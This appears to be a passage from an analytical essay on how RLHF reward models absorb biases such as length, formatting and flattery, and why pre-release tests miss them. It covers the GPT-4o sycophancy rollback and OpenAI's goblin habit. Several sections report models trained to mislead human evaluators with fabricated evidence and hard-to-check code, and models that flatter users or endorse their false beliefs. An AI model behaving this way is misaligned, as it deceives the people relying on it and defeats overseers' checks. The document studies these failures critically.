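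Neither measure is a direct multiple of the raters' lean. Skew ignores the size of the difference in reward, so a reward model that learned exactly the 55% lean from the worked example would have a skew of 100% on pairs that differed only in length. Miscalibration includes the considerable noise in the human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, and report average agreement of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would score 75% if nobody declared a tie, and about 71% if each declared one a third of the time. The human majority still leaned clearly against longer versions overall, so the comparison of 60.1% with 33.7% is more trustworthy than the disagreement on individual pairs.

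### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for these leans in 2,500 examples from Skywork. When only one of two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but people labelled only a small part of the data, according to the source list for its first version in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

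| Source | Pairs | Share | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People, according to the list |

The last entry is doubtful. Liu and colleagues used only WildGuardMix's training set, and *Trust The Typical* (2026), which tests safety filters on the same data, describes that set as labelled by GPT-4. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper behind the dataset, also reports using GPT-4 to assign harmfulness labels to part of it. In any case, Liu and colleagues produced these pairs with a rule, without anyone comparing two answers. Under the rule, refusing beats complying if the request is harmful, and complying beats refusing if it is harmless.

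That leaves about 9% of the pairs based on clear human judgements, or some 220 in a random sample of 2,500. The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study used the second version of the collection, whose mix may differ somewhat, but the 65.5% probably mostly reflects ArmoRM's preference. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and subtracted a fixed amount from some scores to compensate. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that ArmoRM favoured answers with bold text 98% of the time but showed no bias for or against lists.

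The study is therefore good evidence that reward models can rely too heavily on features that are somewhat more common in preferred answers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether human raters caused that imbalance.

### A partial repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to teach the reward models not to rely on these features. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same, so the new pair associated the feature with losing. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in two cases mixed with other examples from Arena.

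On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement differed greatly between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
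| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance, and the vagueness result was measured against the researchers' own judgement. The slight worsening for structure and sycophancy makes sense, because the new pairs always train the model to score a feature lower, and these were the two features it hadn't over-rewarded. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with the repaired reward models, so it is unknown whether one would write better answers.

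### How little biased data it takes

To test whether an imbalance in the data could cause a reward model's bias, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues added a bias to the training data themselves. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed every pair in which either answer contained a list, bold text or another format they were studying, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with one of these formats beat an answer without it, trained a reward model on the mixture, and measured how often the model favoured that format.

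| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Favours lists | Favours bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 pairs were enough to make a neutral reward model favour lists 71.5% of the time. Because the researchers changed only the data, this is direct evidence that the data caused the bias.

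This experiment doesn't show that 100 careless labels could do the same to a real dataset. The list won in every added pair, and none of the other 71,600 pairs contained a list, so the reward model had no evidence against the preference. In ordinary data, thousands of pairs would include a list in just one response, and the list would lose many of them. The experiment is closer to the case of a rare feature, such as an unusual turn of phrase, where a handful of labels may be the reward model's only evidence.

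Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to select answers and for training. With a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, best-of-n sampling raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, in line with the calculation for best-of-16. DPO training with a KL weight of 0.1, on pairs ranked by the reward models, also made both formats more common, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data alone. Removing a format from the preference data therefore didn't remove the bias towards it.

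The increase was largest when DPO training ran in rounds. In each round, the policy generated answers to a third of the prompts (about 20,000), the reward model ranked the answers, and the policy trained on the rankings. The updated policy then generated the answers for the next round. After the first round, the policy used the formats about as much as one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and after the later rounds it used them considerably more.

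Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy's continued exploration, which lets it find and exploit whatever the reward model favours. Another possible reason is that they replaced the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round. The KL penalty then measures distance from the most recent policy instead of the original, and the allowance starts afresh. In the ideal case, $k$ rounds with the same reward give

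$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the same as training once with $\beta/k$. Three rounds would triple the shift in the worked example from 2 standard deviations to 6. Reusing a trained model's answers as examples for its successor can also carry a bias forward, since the successor's reference model then starts with the habit. The experiment doesn't separate exploration from the moving reference model. One way to do so would be to repeat the three rounds with the original reference model kept in place throughout.

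## Why tests before release miss the bias

If training adds 100 words to the average answer, a developer can detect this by counting words. But most of the developer's other tests will score the longer answers as better, because the people and models doing the grading also like long answers. Some harms are hard to see in any single answer and appear only after people have used the model for a while.

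### Held-out accuracy favours the biased reward model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it predicts rater choices it wasn't trained on. Suppose that in half of the test pairs the two answers are equally good, and raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. In the other half, one answer is better, and every reward model under consideration predicts the raters' choice 80% of the time.

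On the equal pairs, an unbiased reward model can only guess, while one that follows length is right 60% of the time. Their overall scores are

$$\text{unbiased: } \tfrac12(50\%) + \tfrac12(80\%) = 65\%, \qquad \text{length-following: } \tfrac12(60\%) + \tfrac12(80\%) = 70\%$$

A developer who keeps the more accurate model therefore keeps the biased one, and collecting more test pairs makes this more certain. If the two models make the same choices wherever quality differs, the biased one scores higher about nine times in ten with 200 test pairs, and almost always with 2,000. It can score higher even if it is less accurate where quality differs. If it predicted only 71% of those choices, it would score 65.5% overall.

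Similarly, in Bu and colleagues' tests on WebGPT, the length-corrected ODIN matched raters less often than the ordinary reward model did. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected ODIN, whether or not it was the better model.

General benchmarks can also miss the problem. When Bharadwaj and colleagues halved the gap between their reward models' biases and people's, RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the earlier scores can't have revealed much of the problem.

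A more revealing test uses pairs in which style favors the rejected answer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) built such a set from Arena votes and tested five public reward models on it. Four chose the preferred answer only 20–36% of the time, and the fifth 51%. These pairs are hard by design, so the scores are a poor measure of overall accuracy, but an overall average can easily hide failures on them. If such pairs make up a tenth of a test set, a reward model that gets 25% of them right and 75% of the rest still scores 70%.

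### People with the same habits judge the finished model

Before release, developers also ask people to compare the new policy's answers with an older model's. In the earlier worked example, training made answers 100 words longer but no better, and raters preferred the new answers 60% of the time. A developer who treats the win rate as the main measure of quality, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would count this as a clear success. By 2019, researchers had already warned about reusing raters this way.

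Evaluators can at least see when an answer is longer, but training could also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to spot. The evaluators would then get worse at their job just as the developer came to rely on them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, both now very old. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' judgments as well as the models' work.

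The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other from Arena votes. For the programming model, they first observed that people checking code mostly run a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

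| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models gave correct answers about as often as before, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. They were still making an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Wrong arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators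 wrote. Wen and colleagues note that a developer who spot-checks a few answers could be fooled in the same way.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left 86–88% of examples without enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the story. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training could reward it only for sounding correct. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

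Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena-vote version of the reading experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would fool people more often.

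Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often lack time to read long documents. Their paper doesn't mention this and presents the setup as standard practice. I wouldn't use their figures to estimate what ordinary RLHF does to evaluators. But the evaluators did accept more wrong answers, whatever the cause. A developer who had cut off the stories by accident and looked only at human approval would have concluded that training was going well.

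### AI judges

Human evaluation is slow, so developers often use a language model as the judge during development. AlpacaEval, a popular test that does this, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers randomised the order of the answers from the start. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that they left length and style uncontrolled because people showed similar biases in the data they had analysed. This made sense for a test meant to predict human choices, but the test couldn't expose a bias that people shared with the judge.

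Developers could then raise their scores by making a model wordier. Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this was by asking models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Original win rate: detailed / normal / concise | Length-controlled win rate: detailed / normal / concise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3% / 50.0% / 22.9% | 51.6% / 50.0% / 41.9% |
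| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2% / 15.8% / 9.4% | 33.8% / 30.2% / 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% / 15.7% / 9.2% | 30.3% / 25.3% / 18.2% |

One extra sentence in the instructions moved the baseline model from an even match with itself to a 64.3% win rate. The length-controlled version fits a regression much like Arena's style control:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

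Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference between the model and the baseline, $\phi$ is the judge's weight on length, and the last term adjusts for the difficulty of request $x$. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rate over all the requests.

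With this correction, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters like long answers too, so the AI judge had probably been giving length even more weight than they did. The improvement was measured on only 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. A benchmark meant to match Arena can't reveal a bias that Arena's voters have. The correction also covers only length, so a developer could still raise the score with another feature the judge likes.

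Flattery may be one such feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who used one of these three models to check for flattery would have relied on a judge that favored it more than people did, though newer judges may do better.

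### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Developers can also tune a model to the taste of voters on public leaderboards, which seem more independent because developers don't choose the voters. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version people could download.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, and fifth with style control on. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A few days later, the standard version ranked 32nd.

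LMArena tightened its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the entry as a chat-optimised version that also performed well on LMArena, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The entry didn't explicitly break the site's rules, according to the same report. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets.

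The fall from second to 32nd is a rough measure of how far tuning for voters can raise a model's rank. It is rough because the two versions may have differed in more than style and because, as The Decoder cautions, neighbouring models' scores were often close. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so either the tuning had also improved its answers or voters liked something about them that the controls didn't cover.

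Meta also tested 27 private models on the site in a single month before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers object that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of them disclose that they worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard.

Picking the highest scorer inflates its score even when the variants are identical. The best of 27 independent measurements is on average about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the winner gains about 20 points by luck, which turns an even match into a predicted win rate of 53%. When the variants do differ, picking the highest scorer is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the voters as the reward model, so it selects for quality and for whatever else voters like.

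Votes are also useful as training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests. They interpreted this as overfitting to Arena. But training on real users' requests might also make a model more useful to those users, and a test drawn from the same requests can't separate the two effects.

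### One answer at a time, before anything happens

Almost all of these tests ask for a verdict on one answer or one pair. A verbal tic can pass such a test every time. Suppose a user enjoys the first "Great question!" by one unit, and each repetition is worth a quarter of a unit less than the one before. The sixth is worth −0.25, and the first ten together are worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}(1 - 0.25k) = 10 - 11.25 = -1.25$$

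A test that shows each rater one such answer records a gain of 1 every time. These numbers are invented, but participants in Juzek and Ward's second experiment did prefer texts containing words that Llama overuses, and they were judging short texts rather than using the model for a month. Paid raters may see the same phrase hundreds of times and tire of it, but they only choose which of two answers is better. If both answers open with "Great question!", that choice can't show that the phrase annoys them.

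Bad advice raises a different problem, because the harm comes after the rating. Liang and colleagues studied this with 200 human participants. Each participant had to buy a product with a required feature, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of two chatbots about the available products. One chatbot had been trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings and the other on their later ratings. The figures below come from the human participants, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

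| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility (−1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for none) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who tested both chatbots in the usual way would have seen the first row and found no reason to prefer either. For the first chatbot, immediate satisfaction had no detectable relationship with how well the purchase served the customer, so those ratings would have been little help in finding the conversations that had gone badly.

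The shopping task makes outcomes unusually easy to observe. Participants spent no real money, picked from a few prepared questions, and found out within minutes whether the television had 8K resolution. Real consequences can take months to appear, and the user may never connect them with the chatbot. A standard rating form in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would have recorded the higher marks for flattering replies but not the harm those replies did.

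### Failures that nobody has listed

All the automatic checks described so far measure something that a person had already thought of. Dubois and colleagues could control for length only because someone had noticed that AI judges favor long answers. *BiasReducer* is more flexible than most methods because it identifies which biases matter most in each new dataset, but it chooses from a fixed list of features supplied by Liu and colleagues. A reward model can show no bias on the listed features and still be biased toward one outside the list.

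Human testers can notice problems that no planned test checks for, but developers may find it hard to act on a feeling. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) describes how OpenAI's expert testers sensed something wrong with a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The other checks, including A/B tests on users, looked good, and the company released the update. Lambert estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measurements and argues that researchers naturally trust these over a gut feeling. Having so many measurements makes it easy to assume that they cover everything important.

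Personalisation makes testing harder because a chatbot that remembers its users can behave differently with each of them. To test for this, a developer would have to invent users with their own histories and preferences. Lambert considers it almost impossible to cover normal use this way.

### Biases that developers do catch

Developers can find some of these biases before release. Length, lists, bold text and emojis are easy to count, and a developer can compare the counts with those of the previous model in minutes. Refusals and agreement with false beliefs take more work to measure, but a few hundred targeted prompts will reveal a large change in either. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed only 100 requests per feature to find that their reward models overvalued jargon and vagueness, and a developer could run the same test before training a policy. Arena's style control showed within days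 that part of the experimental Llama 4's advantage came from style.

Developers sometimes release a model with a bias they already know about. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged ChatGPT's wordiness on the day it was released. Fixing such a bias can make the model look worse. In the worked example, cutting the average answer from 300 words back to 200 would lower the main metric, the win rate against the older model, from 60% to 50%.

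## Two biases found in released ChatGPT models

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. Users' ratings probably helped cause the flattery. A year later, the company explained why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. The habit came from a reward for a playful writing style, and OpenAI doesn't attribute that reward to human raters.

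### What the GPT-4o update rewarded

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of users, and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

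Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an equally good plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs reward gets 30% of the weight, the total difference is

$$0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.06$$

Suppose another change in the update adds 0.1 to the reward for flattering answers. The last column below applies the ideal solution for RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ to a reference model that flatters 20% of the time.

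| Reward used in training | Extra reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | −0.30 | 1% |
| Main reward and the other change | −0.20 | 3% |
| Main reward and thumbs | −0.06 | 12% |
| All three | +0.04 | 27% |

The thumbs reward makes flattery about ten times as common, even though the total reward still discourages it. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would underestimate their joint effect, because the model flatters more than it did before training only when all the changes are combined.

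Lambert understands why frustrated people press thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. The person who rates the answer is also the person who wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces sycophancy, as does OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, but the suspicion is untested.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the reward weights or any measurement of flattery before and after the update. In a shorter statement earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

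### The checks it passed

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discourages it.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings were now also part of the training reward, so a good result partly showed that the model had learned to get a thumbs-up.

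Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. As with Meta's private variants on Arena, users' liking for flattery could therefore influence the result twice, once in training and again when OpenAI chose among the versions.

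The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but "slightly off" still seems to understate the team's concern.

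### Withdrawing the update

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and decided by Sunday to withdraw the model. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

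The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed recent updates for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates, and report that OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

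GG complicates the explanation, because if the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. User ratings may have influenced earlier models in some other way, since OpenAI's first statement describes them as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for a couple of years, apparently without using them as a reward.

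Training a model to sound friendly is another possible cause. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o, to be warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up. OpenAI had been working on ChatGPT's personality through several updates, so training for friendliness could have contributed to the flattery in both GG and HH.

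Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases aren't broken down by version, and HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so they are weak evidence about the April update in particular. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating.

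### Promised changes and outside criticism

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

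In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. It did not promise in either statement to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly violated the company's own Model Spec, and he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the intended ones. The flattery was therefore an error under OpenAI's written policy, even when users enjoyed it.

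Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and retreated only when users objected. Lambert disagrees and calls it a training and evaluation error. People who train model behaviour at several labs told him that they don't consider user retention at all. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both accounts can be true, because a team can train a model without considering retention and the company can still release whichever candidate brings the most people back.

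### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI did release the promised choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would undercut pretension with playful language.

The first sign of trouble came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, but if one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so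 afterward.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in goblin mentions. Employees and users noticed, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per answer with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt's instruction to use playful language could have caused that. So OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how each reward had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

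The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions triple from 3% to 9% of Nerdy answers, they might triple from 0.04% to 0.12% of the others. A habit can spread this way and still look peculiar to one personality, because the ratio between the two rates stays the same.

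OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the rest of the model. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, an AI grader with a description of the style, or something else. It says only that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The episode is therefore good evidence that the effects of rewarding a style can spread beyond the intended setting, but it isn't evidence that human raters prefer creature metaphors.

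### The reuse loop

Developers often train a model on examples written by earlier models, and OpenAI thinks this helped the goblins multiply. It describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
2. The model writes more answers with goblins in them.
3. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model trained on those examples mentions goblins even more readily.

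A little algebra shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let $p_t$ be the share of answers that mention goblins in model generation $t$. A fraction $s$ of the next generation's fine-tuning examples comes from this model, and the rest mention goblins at an ordinary rate $h$. Reinforcement learning then multiplies the rate by $k$. While goblins remain rare,

$$p_{t+1} = k\,[(1-s)\,h + s\,p_t]$$

Suppose $h$ is 1 in 10,000 and $k = 3$. With no reuse, the rate of goblins stays at 3 in 10,000. If a fifth of the examples are reused answers, it levels off at 6 in 10,000. If half are, it rises over four generations from 3 to 6, 10.5, and about 17 in 10,000, and continues to grow. This happens whenever $ks$ is at least 1, so a modest reward can make a habit common if the developer reuses enough of the model's writing.

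Removing the reward sets $k$ to 1, but with half the examples reused, the excess over the ordinary rate only halves in each generation. To end the problem at once, the developer also has to clean the examples.

This helps explain why GPT-5.5 still overused creature words. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics in the data, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

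The loop fits these facts, but OpenAI didn't measure how much of the increase the loop caused. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici notes that OpenAI's account also leaves out, among other things, absolute rates, confidence intervals, and how much of the effect came from each of the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the reused examples, and users who picked up the model's style and fed it back.

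### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered them out of its training data. A word filter alone would leave the reward in place, and the model could shift to another playful word, as Bogdanovici predicts it will.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which says to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. After the release, people found the instruction and joked about it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI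 tried to make it nerdy* suggests that this attention prompted OpenAI's report of 29 April, which includes a command for users who want the goblin references back.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins. They varied the system prompt, and one version was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins afterwards, averaged over several persona prompts.

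| Goblin training | Mentions under the same persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When the models learned the goblin habit only under a persona, it stayed confined to that persona. When they already had the habit in general, further training under a persona also strengthened it under other prompts, from 46.4% to 68.0%. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI if reused examples first made goblins a general habit and the Nerdy reward then reinforced it. But the comparison is loose, because these models learned by imitating examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned the habit from a reward.

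Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the habit. They trained models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", with a KL penalty for changing their answers when there was no system prompt. In one model, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use such a penalty before knowing which habit will spread to other prompts, whereas a word filter requires knowing which words to block.

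### Why one took days and the other months

OpenAI recognised the flattery within three days of starting the rollout, but took months to trace the cause of the goblin mentions after first measuring them. People noticed the flattery because it was extreme and arrived suddenly. The goblins were harder to notice because a single mention is harmless and even charming, and the increase was spread over several releases.

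The flattery was also easier to undo, at least in part, because OpenAI could restore the previous version within a day. Going back to a model without the goblin habit would have meant giving up several generations of improvements, and the training examples for GPT-5.5 already contained the habit.

The cause of the goblins was easier to trace than that of the flattery, because a program can count a word and compare the scores of answers with and without it. Flattery has no single word to search for, and OpenAI published no comparable audit of the GPT-4o rewards. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay published a week after OpenAI's report, argues that the company noticed this leak only because it appeared as one searchable noun. It suggests that most leaks will be subtler, such as a drift in formatting or in how confident the model sounds. This is plausible, but the essay has no data on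 how common such leaks are. Its description of the fix as "asking the model nicely" covers only the Codex instruction, not the changes to the reward and the data.

### Evidence on newer models

Few measurements show whether later models have similar problems. Wu and colleagues searched for evidence on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026 and found little they could use to compare the newest ones. In Anthropic's automated sycophancy audit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Each average comes from about 4,000 test conversations, but the scores don't measure how often either model flatters real users.

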